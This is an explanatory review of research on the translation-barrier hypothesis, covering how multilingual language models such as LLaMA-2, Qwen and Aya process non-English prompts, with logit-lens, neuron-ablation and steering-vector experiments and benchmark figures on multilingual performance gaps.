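# The translation-barrier hypothesis: how multilingual language models find an answer and fail to express it in the target language

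## What the hypothesis says and the background it needs

Large language models often give poor answers in languages other than English. One proposed explanation, the translation-barrier hypothesis, is that a model frequently works out the right answer in its middle layers but then fails, in its last layers, to put it into the language of the reply. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, a question in Chinese about the capital of Canada. When they decoded the model's middle layers, they found the English word "Ottawa", but the model's output was 多伦多, the Chinese name for Toronto.

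Anyone who saw only the output would conclude that the model had never learned the capital of Canada. Chinese is widely spoken, but it made up only about 0.13% of this model's training text, against 89.7% for English, as Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues note in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). Researchers call a language low-resource when there is little text to train on, and high-resource when there is a lot. Swahili, Zulu and Nepali are low-resource for almost every model.

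### The gap in 2026

The strongest models now score only a few points lower in other languages than in English, at least on short questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages, checked by bilingual medical experts. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in English and five other well-supported languages. Open models did much worse, with a gap of 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B. The gap also varied among the three languages. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points below English in Thai and 28.9 points below in Zulu. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found similar drops for a newer model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, which scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages on question answering, and 99.2 and 96.4 on mathematics.

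The gap is wider on longer tasks, even in languages with plenty of text. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. The agents' success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in ten other languages, most of them well supported, than in English. The researchers traced the failures of one agent, Claude 4.7 Opus, and attributed about a third of its gap to faulty translation of the test itself.

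None of these scores shows where an answer went wrong. A model can misread a question in Zulu, lack the fact, or have the fact but write bad Zulu, and the hypothesis concerns only the last. Multiple-choice questions hardly test it, since the model needs to write almost no Zulu to pick an option. The open-ended questions in *HealMed* test it more directly. Across ten models, the language model that graded the replies flagged terminology problems in 64.2% of the Zulu replies and wrong or mixed languages in 30.9%. GPT-5.4 scored about the same overall in the lower-resource languages (4.35 out of 5) as in the others (4.31). So the problems with written answers occur mainly in open models, which are also the only ones whose layers outside researchers can inspect.

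How well a model handles a language depends heavily on how much text in that language was available for training. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They found that the penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking as new models are released.

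### How a model arrives at its next word

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest LLaMA-2 and 80 in the largest. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its result to the vector that came in. If h_i stands for the vector at one position after layer i, and f_i for everything that layer i computes from this position and the earlier ones, then

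h_i = h_(i−1) + f_i

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. The Canada question ends with "The answer is:", so the vector that matters is the one at the final colon. It starts out representing the colon itself, and after the last of 32 additions it has to represent a prediction of what comes next.

To read off that prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by its output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix or W_U. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so this gives one score per token, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The program that runs the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and sends the longer text through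 the stack again to get the next token.

When people say a model "translates" internally, they mean a process within a single pass through the layers, while the model is producing one token. The model does not write an English sentence along the way.

### The logit lens

The vector has the same length after every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output matrix early. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this trick in 2020 under the name logit lens. For a middle layer i it gives the probabilities

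p_i = softmax(W_U norm(h_i))

Here norm is the rescaling step that the model applies just before its output matrix. In the LLaMA models, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

A toy version of the Canada question, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, each vector has two entries, and the learned weights are all 1. After some middle layer the vector is (2.8, 0.4). The mean of its squared entries is 4, so norm divides the vector by 2 and gives (1.4, 0.2). The later layers add a total of (−3.6, 5.2) to the unnormalized vector, making it (−0.8, 5.6) at the last layer. Norm then divides it by 4 and gives (−0.2, 1.4).

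| Word | Row of W_U | Middle layer: score | Middle layer: probability | Last layer: score | Last layer: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | (2, −1) | 2.6 | 72% | −1.8 | 1% |
| 渥太华 (Ottawa) | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 26% | 1.2 | 14% |
| 多伦多 (Toronto) | (−1, 2) | −1.0 | 2% | 3.0 | 85% |

The middle-layer score for "Ottawa" is 2 × 1.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.6. Its exponential is about 13.5, and the three exponentials add up to about 18.8, so "Ottawa" has a probability of about 72%. A user of this toy model would see only the right-hand column and would get Toronto. With the lens, a researcher can also see that Ottawa led by a wide margin in the middle layer, in English, and that later additions moved the vector towards Chinese but to the wrong word.

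The lens is appealing largely because it needs no training of its own. However, it treats a middle-layer vector as if the last layer had produced it, and the model's training does not guarantee that the two layers encode information in the same way.

### The hypothesis

The idea that models translate internally grew out of work on external translation. Before anyone had looked for a pivot language inside these models, several groups had found that models often did better when somebody translated the question into English, let the model answer in English, and translated the answer back. Wendler and colleagues asked whether models prompted in another language do this internally, without being told to. Many people already assumed they did, including a writer quoted in the paper who claimed in 2023 that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian".

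In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) build on this to explain errors. They start from a two-stage cascade inside the model. In the task-solving stage, the middle layers work out the content of the answer, largely without regard to the target language (the language in which the model is meant to reply). In the translation stage, the last few layers turn that content into words in the target language. The hypothesis is that failures in the translation stage account for "a large proportion of poor quality final outputs for multilingual generation".

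The test case is the translation of single words, where the two stages are easy to tell apart. When a model is asked to translate the Spanish *gato* into Marathi, it has solved the task once its middle layers represent the concept of a cat, in any language, and it has translated successfully if it outputs the Marathi word for cat.

"A large proportion" is imprecise, and so is "an important culprit", the wording in the version that Bafna and colleagues published in December 2025. In practice, they ask whether the translation stage accounts for more than half of the failures in a given language pair, and it did for most of the pairs they tried. They tested word translation and do not claim that the hypothesis holds for every task. With a summary or a long answer, it is harder to say what a correct middle-layer state would look like, or whether a model solves the task once for the whole text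 or again for each fragment.

Three claims are easily run together here:

- Processing falls into stages, with the content of the answer settled before its wording in the target language.
- The middle stage runs in English.
- Most failures in other languages arise in the last stage.

A model can have the stages without using English in the middle. Its middle layers could represent a concept that belongs to no particular language, or could draw on several languages at once. The evidence leans this way. Of the correct answers that Bafna and colleagues decoded from middle layers, 48.5% were in English for Llama-3.1, a later Meta model, and 30.7% for Aya-23, a model built for 23 languages. Most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. Wendler and colleagues saw English come first in LLaMA-2, but they still prefer to describe the middle layers as an abstract concept space that lies closer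 to English than to other languages.

Finding English in a model's middle layers would not show that the last stage causes its bad output. The model could do all its work in English and make most of its mistakes there, because it misinterpreted the question or never learned the fact. The last layers would then be accurately translating wrong answers.

The claim about failures depends on the model working in stages, because it attributes failures to the last stage, but it does not depend on the middle layers using English. A model whose middle layers hold a mixture of Spanish, French and English can fail just as badly in Marathi. The many demonstrations of English words in middle layers therefore do little by themselves to support the translation-barrier hypothesis. Supporting it requires a count of failures, sorted by the stage at which they arose.

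Bafna and colleagues argue that if the last stage is the weak point, developers could rework the final layers and keep relying on the model's own ability to solve problems. If task solving itself fails when the target is a low-resource language, it makes more sense to let the model answer in a high-resource language and invest in a separate system to translate the output.

### Two stages or three

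The explicit translation pipeline has three steps, which are translating the question into English, answering it in English, and translating the answer back. In the corresponding three-stage version of the idea, a model's early layers translate the prompt, its middle layers solve the task, and its last layers translate the answer. Bafna and colleagues use two stages, with no separate stage for understanding the prompt.

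The same error can be classified differently under the two-stage and three-stage accounts. For example, Aya-23 does not officially support Telugu, and when Bafna and colleagues gave it Telugu words to translate, it mostly had no right answer in any layer, whatever the target language. On the two-stage account, that is a failure of task solving and counts against the translation-barrier hypothesis. On the three-stage account, it is also a translation failure, but at the input rather than the output. A claim such as "translation causes most errors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which account its author has in mind.

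Wang and colleagues use "three-stage" in a different sense, to describe how a model recalls facts. The model first identifies the relation in question (capital of), then retrieves the object (Ottawa), and then switches to the target language. This scheme divides task solving into two stages and does not include translation of the prompt, so it is a more detailed variant of the two-stage version.

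## The first step: reading a prompt that is not in English

In the three-stage account, a model's early layers turn a non-English prompt into a form its middle layers can use. Researchers often call this implicit translation.

In the Chinese question about the capital of Canada, the name 加拿大 has a separate vocabulary entry from the English word "Canada" and starts out as a different vector. The software may also split the Chinese name into several tokens. The idea is that attention in the first layers gathers these pieces at one position, and the feed-forward steps add information about what they name. If this works, the vector at that position comes to resemble the one the model would have at "Canada" in the English question, and later layers can use what they learned about Canada, mostly from English text. Otherwise, the later layers process a different question from the one the user asked.

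### Comparing hidden states across languages

The usual way to look for this is to run the same sentence through a model in two languages and compare the vectors, or hidden states, after every layer. The two versions rarely have the same number of tokens, so Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, averaged the vectors over all the tokens of each prompt. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two averages a and b:

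cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For multiple-choice questions in English and five other languages, similarity to English rose sharply in the early layers, stayed level in the middle, and fell in the last layers.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for Korean and Chinese in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, using general questions and mathematics problems. In both languages, the hidden states became very similar to the English ones in the early layers. Chinese came closer to English than Korean did, which the researchers attribute to the larger amount of Chinese in the training text.

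A high cosine is hard to interpret on its own. Hidden states from the same layer can point in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about, so a score of 0.95 for translated pairs would mean little if unrelated pairs scored 0.93. Comparing against random pairs addresses this problem. For example, *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared each Finnish news sentence with its English translation and with 50 random English sentences. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) subtracted the similarity of unrelated sentences from that of translations and found the largest difference in the middle layers. This difference is better evidence than a high cosine alone that the languages share meaning in those layers. Kim and colleagues mention no baseline of this kind.

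Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can show that Korean and English states converge, but not that the Korean states moved to where the English ones already were. Convergence is therefore as consistent with a shared concept space as with translation into English.

Hidden states that are close to their English counterparts don't guarantee a right answer either. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared hidden states across languages at various points in a model's written reasoning. In German, the states were nearly as close to the English ones on problems the model got wrong as on those it got right. In Swahili, they were further from the English ones than in German, whether the model got the problem right or wrong.

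### Switching off a language in the early layers

To test whether a model depends on its early layers to read a prompt, researchers have to damage those layers and see what the model can no longer do, because similarity cannot show dependence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, the paper that introduced the three-stage picture.

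Researchers decoded every layer's hidden states into tokens while models processed non-English questions. The first layers gave mostly non-English tokens, the middle layers mostly English ones, and the last layers mostly non-English ones again. The researchers proposed that a model converts the question into English to understand it, solves the task in English, and generates a reply in the original language. They also proposed that, in the middle stage, attention does the reasoning in English while the feed-forward steps supply knowledge from many languages. The intermediate language need not be English. In Chinese Llama, a Llama model with extra training on Chinese, the middle layers decoded mainly to Chinese.

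To test the proposal, Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons that matter to a particular language. They counted each row or column of a parameter matrix as a neuron, and measured its importance for a text by how much the layer's output changed when they set it to zero. A neuron counted as German if its importance passed a threshold on every document in a German collection. A German neuron could also matter to English under this definition, so they tested the models in English too.

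The neurons the researchers found made up about 0.13% of the total. They switched these neurons off in two 32-layer models: Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-2, and Mistral-7B. On summarization in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, Vicuna's average score fell from 26.6 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

They then switched off neurons in one group of layers at a time. The early group was the first eight layers in Vicuna and the first six in Mistral, and the last group was the final two layers in Vicuna and the final three in Mistral. For German, Chinese and Spanish in turn, they disabled that language's neurons and measured accuracy in that language and in English on XQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

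| Neurons switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Random, early layers | 57.8 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| Language-specific, early layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Language-specific, middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Language-specific, last layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

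Damaging these neurons in the early layers lowered scores by more than seven points in the other languages and by about one in English. Damage in the middle layers lowered scores in the other languages even more, but it also lowered them in English, severely in Vicuna. The early layers are therefore distinctive because damage there has little effect on English, as one would expect if these neurons convert other languages into a common form.

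One weakness in the design is that Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries between the groups by trying several on the Chinese part of XQuAD and keeping those that lowered Chinese scores most and English scores least. The choice mattered in Vicuna, where disabling the Chinese neurons in the first eight layers lowered the Chinese score by 10.6 points, but disabling them in the first six lowered it by only 0.4. Still, the effect also appeared in the two languages that weren't used to choose the boundaries. German scores fell by 9.6 points in Vicuna and 6.2 in Mistral, and Spanish scores fell by 3.2 and 6.6.

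The evidence for the last stage is much weaker. When Zhao and colleagues disabled only the neurons in the last layers, summarization scores outside English fell from 26.6 to 25.7 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 24.3 in Mistral. Scores fell to near zero only when they disabled the neurons in every layer.

Two other studies support the importance of the early layers. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used a different method and found most such neurons in the first and last layers. Kim and colleagues used Zhao's method to find Korean neurons, then disabled 100 at a time while models tried to correct faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B's score in Korean fell from 34.66 to 8.80 when the disabled neurons were in the early layers, and to 26.91 when they were in the middle layers. Disabling random neurons left it at 34.61. Disabling early-layer Korean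 neurons also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 39.33 to 13.85 and Qwen2.5-32B's from 68.57 to 26.05.

These drops are too large to be noise, though noise was considerable (disabling random neurons raised Qwen2.5-32B's score by more than five points). Kim and colleagues do not report English scores with the same neurons disabled, so their experiment alone cannot show that the damage was specific to Korean. They also found that a smaller share of the early Korean neurons was active on mathematics than on general questions, and they suspect that models are worse at translating mathematics internally.

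### How much of the gap comes from misreading

Models need their early layers to read Korean, but this does not show how often they misread it. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tried to measure how often reasoning models misread questions. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they reply. In this study, the traces were mostly in English, whatever the language of the question.

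The trace sometimes shows that a model misread the prompt. One Korean problem asked how much shorter a candle becomes between 1 pm and 5 pm if it melts by 2 centimetres every hour. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, misread this as a "matchstick" that shrinks by 2 centimetres every minute. Its multiplication was correct for that rate, but the result was 480 centimetres instead of 8. The trace also contains doubts about whether such a large number is possible.

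Kang and colleagues divide the process into understanding the question (putting it into English in the trace), reasoning in English, and replying in the language of the question. For each language, they define the gap H as the model's accuracy in its best language minus its accuracy in the given language. They then try to repair one stage at a time.

To repair understanding, they began the reasoning trace with "I understand the question as", followed by the benchmark's correct English translation of the question, and let the model continue from there. To repair generation, they ignored the final reply and took the answer from the reasoning trace. This raises the score of a model that reaches the right answer in its trace but garbles it in the reply. They had no direct way to repair reasoning, so they attributed the rest of the gap to it.

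Let S_0 be accuracy with no repair, S_U with the translation, S_T with the answer taken from the trace, and S_UT with both. Then

understanding = ½ [(S_U − S_0) + (S_UT − S_T)]

generation = ½ [(S_T − S_0) + (S_UT − S_U)]

reasoning = H − understanding − generation

Each of the first two lines gives the average of a repair's effect alone and its effect when the other repair is already in place. Kang and colleagues replace negative values with zero.

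Their main models were Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and they repeated the tests on three other sizes of Qwen3. The ten languages were English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The questions came from two benchmarks:

- Polymath, a set of mathematics problems. They used three difficulty levels, from school word problems to competition problems, with 125 problems per language at each level.
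- MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice test, from which they took 257 science, engineering and mathematics questions per language.

They ran every test three times and averaged the results.

On the easiest Polymath problems, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5 in English and 29.3 in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. The English translation raised the Swahili score to 88.0, taking the answer from the trace raised it to only 31.7, and doing both raised it to 90.1. The translation therefore added 58.7 points when used alone and 58.4 when the answer was also taken from the trace. The average of these gains, about 58.6 points, is the part of the gap attributed to understanding, or 87%. Generation accounts for 3% and reasoning for the remaining 10%.

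The table shows Swahili scores on the same problems for all five models. The last column applies the formulas above to those scores.

| Model | English, no repair | Swahili, no repair | Answer from trace | English translation | Both | Understanding / reasoning / generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 67.7 | 79.5 | 79% / 13% / 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 31.7 | 88.0 | 90.1 | 87% / 10% / 3% |
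| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91% / 6% / 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 87% / 13% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 55% / 40% / 5% |

Results were similar on harder problems. At the highest of the three difficulty levels, understanding still accounts for about 86% of Qwen3-4B's Swahili gap. But the result applies mainly to languages that the models read poorly. In German, where Qwen3-4B scored only 8.5 points lower than in English on the easy problems, understanding accounts for 22% of the gap and reasoning for 78%, by the same formulas. Kang and colleagues gave more weight to languages with larger gaps when they combined languages, so their overall finding that understanding is the main cause in most cases and generation contributes little mostly reflects Swahili and Telugu.

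A separate test supports the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues had the five models translate sentences from each language into English, and GPT-4.1 graded the translations. Translation quality correlated at 0.951 with reasoning accuracy relative to the model's best language.

Some other effect of the inserted text, such as giving the model a confident start, seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement, because the same insertion slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score in English, from 96.5 to 95.2, and three other wordings gave similar results overall. A more serious limitation is that the "reasoning" category includes any failure that neither repair fixed, so the 78% for German is not a measurement of faulty logic.

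The share of the gap attributed to generation also depends on how well the model understood the question. In Swahili, taking the answer from Qwen3-1.7B's trace added only 1.1 points when the model had no translation of the question, but 11.8 points when it had one. A model that misreads nearly every question rarely has a right answer to lose in its reply, so generation losses show up only once the model has a translation. The formula averages the two gains, which gives generation 8% of the gap.

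### Why "generation" here does not mean the last layers

The stages in this study are stretches of text. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the model produces each one with a full pass through its early, middle and last layers. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote "matchstick", its last layers were already turning an internal state into an English word. Kang and colleagues place that step in the understanding stage, but Bafna and colleagues place it in the translation stage, which they locate in the last layers of every pass.

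The study therefore does not show which layers misread the candle problem. The experiments by Zhao and by Kim suggest the early layers, but Kang and colleagues did not disable neurons or decode middle layers. Their understanding stage requires the model both to understand the Korean and to express it in English, and the inserted translation does both for the model.

The small share for generation is even weaker evidence about the last layers. A model that reasons in English needs no Swahili until its final reply, where these benchmarks require only a number or an option letter. A reply in ungrammatical Swahili with the right number gets full marks. The models also wrote less of their replies in the language of the question on the medium and hard Polymath problems than on the easy ones.

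A model that answers without a reasoning trace cannot first write down an English version of a Swahili question. It has to get from the question to a Swahili word in the forward passes that produce the reply. It can fail to understand the input, as Aya-23 mostly did with Telugu source words, or it can represent the right concept but produce the wrong word. The second kind of failure cannot show up in Kang and colleagues' scores, because the correct answer in their tests is almost never a Swahili word.

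## The middle layers: the answer appears first, often as an English word

To find out whether a model has a right answer and then loses it, researchers need to ask questions whose answer is a word in the target language and decode the layers before the last. Wendler and colleagues designed such questions for LLaMA-2, and much of the later work on the middle layers builds on their results. They tested all three sizes of the model, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

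### Three tasks with one right word

Each prompt had to make the next word obvious, so that the researchers knew what to look for. They used three kinds:

- **Translation:** The prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, *fleur* ("flower"), and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. Other versions start from German or Russian.
- **Repetition:** The layout is the same, but each Chinese word stands next to a copy of itself.
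- **Cloze (filling a gap):** After two solved examples comes a sentence with a missing word, such as one about something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens.

The word also had to show which language it came from, but the logit lens gives probabilities for tokens, and a token such as "an" occurs in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore searched LLaMA-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, and used 139 of them. They then translated the words into German, French and Russian and dropped any that began with the same token as the English word, as *photographier* does with "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

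Only the Chinese words are all single tokens. The share is 55% in French, 43% in German and 13% in Russian. To handle the rest, the researchers defined the probability of a language at layer i as

P_i(language) = sum of p_i(t) over every token t that can begin the right word in that language

The tokens "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower" all count as English "flower". The Chinese results are the cleanest because they depend least on such word fragments.

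### From "fleur" to 花

When LLaMA-2 translates *fleur* into Chinese, the lens gives neither "flower" nor 花 any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. It spreads probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rises sharply. It then declines while the probability of 花 slowly grows, overtakes it, and rises steeply in about the last five layers. The French word's probability stays essentially zero throughout.

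This order held for all three model sizes and for almost every combination of task and language. Mistral-7B, from a different company, behaved the same way. The one exception was copying Chinese words, where the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary explains this, and that the detour through English is shorter when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

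The test of Estonian with the smallest model fits that explanation poorly. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet when the model copied Estonian words, Estonian became more probable than English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. A simpler possibility is that copying requires less processing of meaning, so the model can carry the word directly from the prompt to the output.

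The results on the other two Estonian tasks fit the translation-barrier hypothesis better. In translation, the middle layers again favoured the English word, but the model's final answer was right much less often than in the better-supported languages. On the cloze task, the model never succeeded at the last layer, but the right Estonian word had a probability slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens mainly showed English. The model may therefore have come closer to the answer in the middle layers than at the last one, though the probabilities are too small to be strong evidence.

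### Concepts that lie closer to English

Any part of the vector at right angles to every row of the output matrix has no effect on the lens's scores, but later layers can still use it. On these geometric grounds, Wendler and colleagues reject the idea that the model first produces the word "flower" and then starts again to translate it.

To estimate how much of a vector h bears on the next word, they defined its token energy E:

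E(h)² = [average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t] / [average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens s and t]

Here u_t is the row for token t. An energy of 100% would mean that the vector is about as close to the rows as the rows are to one another. The table shows the results for the largest model when it translated into Chinese. The lens's uncertainty is in bits, where 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens are equally likely and 1 bit would mean a choice between two equally likely tokens.

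| Layers | Uncertainty | Token energy | Leading language | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none | combining the input tokens into larger units |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English | working with concepts |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese | choosing a word in the target language |

After "flower" appeared, the energy stayed flat for another 30 layers and rose only when Chinese replaced English. If the middle layers held "flower" in the form the model uses to output words, one would have expected the energy to rise when that word appeared.

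Wendler and colleagues infer that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, along with information such as the context and the target language. Words for "flower" in every language lie fairly close to this concept, and the English word lies closest because so much of the training data was in English. The last layers discard information that isn't needed to predict the next word and turn the vector towards 花. On this view, English affects which concepts the model has and how they are arranged, but the model does not, strictly speaking, pass through an English word.

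The energy measurements show that the lens misses most of the middle-layer vector, but they do not show that the missed part contains concepts. The researchers say they know little about how this space is organized.

### Which words pass through English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked at whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, which are more complex to write than a single missing noun. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. The grammatical words *du* and *le* did not appear in English first. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared in the middle layers several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb, which suggests that the model may plan some words ahead.

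To see how general this was, they had four models generate 720 sentences each. For every word, they gave GPT-4o the English words that the lens had found across the layers and asked whether any of them was a translation or a close synonym. In Mandarin, the share of words with an English stage fell as the number of languages that a model officially covers rose:

| Model | Languages covered | Mandarin words with an English stage |
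|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

Nouns and verbs were the most likely to pass through English. In Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did.

These percentages are probably somewhat high, because the lens produces a long list of candidates for each word and the grading was generous. GPT-4o's instructions include a worked example in which "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch *waarop* ("on which"). Words that English shares with the other language, such as "water" in Dutch, also count, although the researchers report separately how many there were. The differences between models and between kinds of word are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

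Schut and colleagues then tested whether English matters to what a model writes. They used steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to the residual stream to push the output in some direction. A vector for love, for instance, is the hidden state for "love" minus the one for "hate":

v = h(love) − h(hate), and then h_i becomes h_i + γv

The number γ sets the strength. The researchers added one vector for a topic and another for the output language, and counted the result as a success if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the topic word. Topic vectors made from English text generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from text in the output language.

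Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that models choose content words in a space centred on English. If the space were the same for every language, they argue, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. Another possible explanation is that a model that has seen far more English represents English examples more accurately, which would give a cleaner vector for the same concept. Topic vectors from different languages were in fact quite similar, with a cosine of about 0.8.

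### Pivot, shared space or separate spaces

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from experiments like these, and each leads to different predictions.

| Account | What the middle layers hold | What the lens should find | Which steering vectors should work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pivot | representations of English words | English, whatever the prompt | those made from English |
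| Shared concept space | meanings, much the same in every language | the main training language, or a mixture | vectors from any language, about equally |
| Separate spaces | a different representation for each language | the language of the prompt | those made from the same language |

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for a shared space. The name refers to a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses. Wu and colleagues propose that a model's middle layers do something similar for languages, arithmetic, computer code, images and sound. Researchers can partly read this shared space through words of the model's main training language.

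They first measured the similarity between 5,260 Chinese sentences and their English translations in four models, and subtracted the similarity between unrelated sentences. The difference was largest in the middle layers, even in BLOOM, a model whose training text has no dominant language. They then used the logit lens on Wikipedia sentences. LLaMA-2 and Llama-3, trained mostly on English, showed English in the middle layers when they processed Chinese. Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, showed Chinese there when it processed English.

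BLOOM's middle layers showed no clear language, and the nearest tokens were usually symbols without any obvious meaning. Tamo and colleagues also found no bias towards English in BLOOM, but they did find a persistent one in the middle layers of Qwen. BLOOM brings translations close together without any readable pivot, and Baichuan-2 has a pivot other than English, which is strong evidence that English is not a necessary step.

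Wu and colleagues also steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative sentiment in Spanish and Chinese text. Vectors made from the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as vectors made from their Spanish or Chinese equivalents. This fits a shared space better than Schut and colleagues' results do, but the two tests differ, because it is easier to make a text more cheerful than to make it include a particular word. Both studies found that English vectors affect text in other languages, which would be surprising if each language had a fully separate space.

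*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found signs of sharing between languages in the middle layers of a model that takes sound as input. The recordings and prompts were entirely in English, but only 52.6% of the leading words decoded from those layers were English, and 38.5% were Chinese. The concept of music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. The middle layers probably represented the concept itself, and the lens returned whichever words were close to it, since it is hard to see why a model would translate English into Chinese to answer in English.

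A shared space need not be neutral between languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and a second language. Adding the second language changed how the models arranged English concepts, and on average the changes were largest in the middle layers. So the languages a model is trained on influence one another, as one would expect if they share a space, and that space depends on the mix of languages in its training text.

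### The case for separate spaces

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, came to a different view of larger models. They gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. At every fourth layer, they compared the probability of the answer options in the language of the question with that of the same options in English:

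R = log [p(options in the question's language) / p(options in English)]

A positive R means the layer is closer to the question's language. In the smaller models, R was negative in the middle layers, which matches the English phase in LLaMA-2. In larger models, it tended to be positive. In Gemma 2 27B, for example, the question's language overtook English at layer 22 and stayed ahead.

The model also tended to be less accurate in languages with a higher R, and its answers in them agreed less with its answers in other languages. Lim and colleagues conclude that a model working in a single language's space has less access to what it learned in others. They also report that this link is weaker in larger models, which may have learned enough in each language to answer without the shared space.

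The correlations vary between models. On a test of common sense in ten languages, R correlated with accuracy at −0.9 in all three Qwen models. In the Gemma 2 models, from smallest to largest, the correlations were −0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, so the link did not weaken with size on this test. These correlations also cannot separate the effect of R from the effects of other differences between languages, such as the amount of training text.

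A steering experiment by Lim and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They averaged the difference between hidden states for English questions and for the same questions in another language, then added that average to the residual stream. This made the smaller models more accurate in other languages and more consistent with their English answers. Steering in the opposite direction made them worse. Steering towards English helped larger models less.

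Another reason to be cautious about the large models is that the prompts list the answer options in the language of the question, but not in English. A model can therefore raise the probability of the native-language options just by preparing to copy them, and Wendler and colleagues saw the weakest English phase when the task was copying. Size alone does not explain the results either, since the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 had a clear English phase, and Wu and colleagues found much the same trends in 70-billion-parameter models as in smaller ones.

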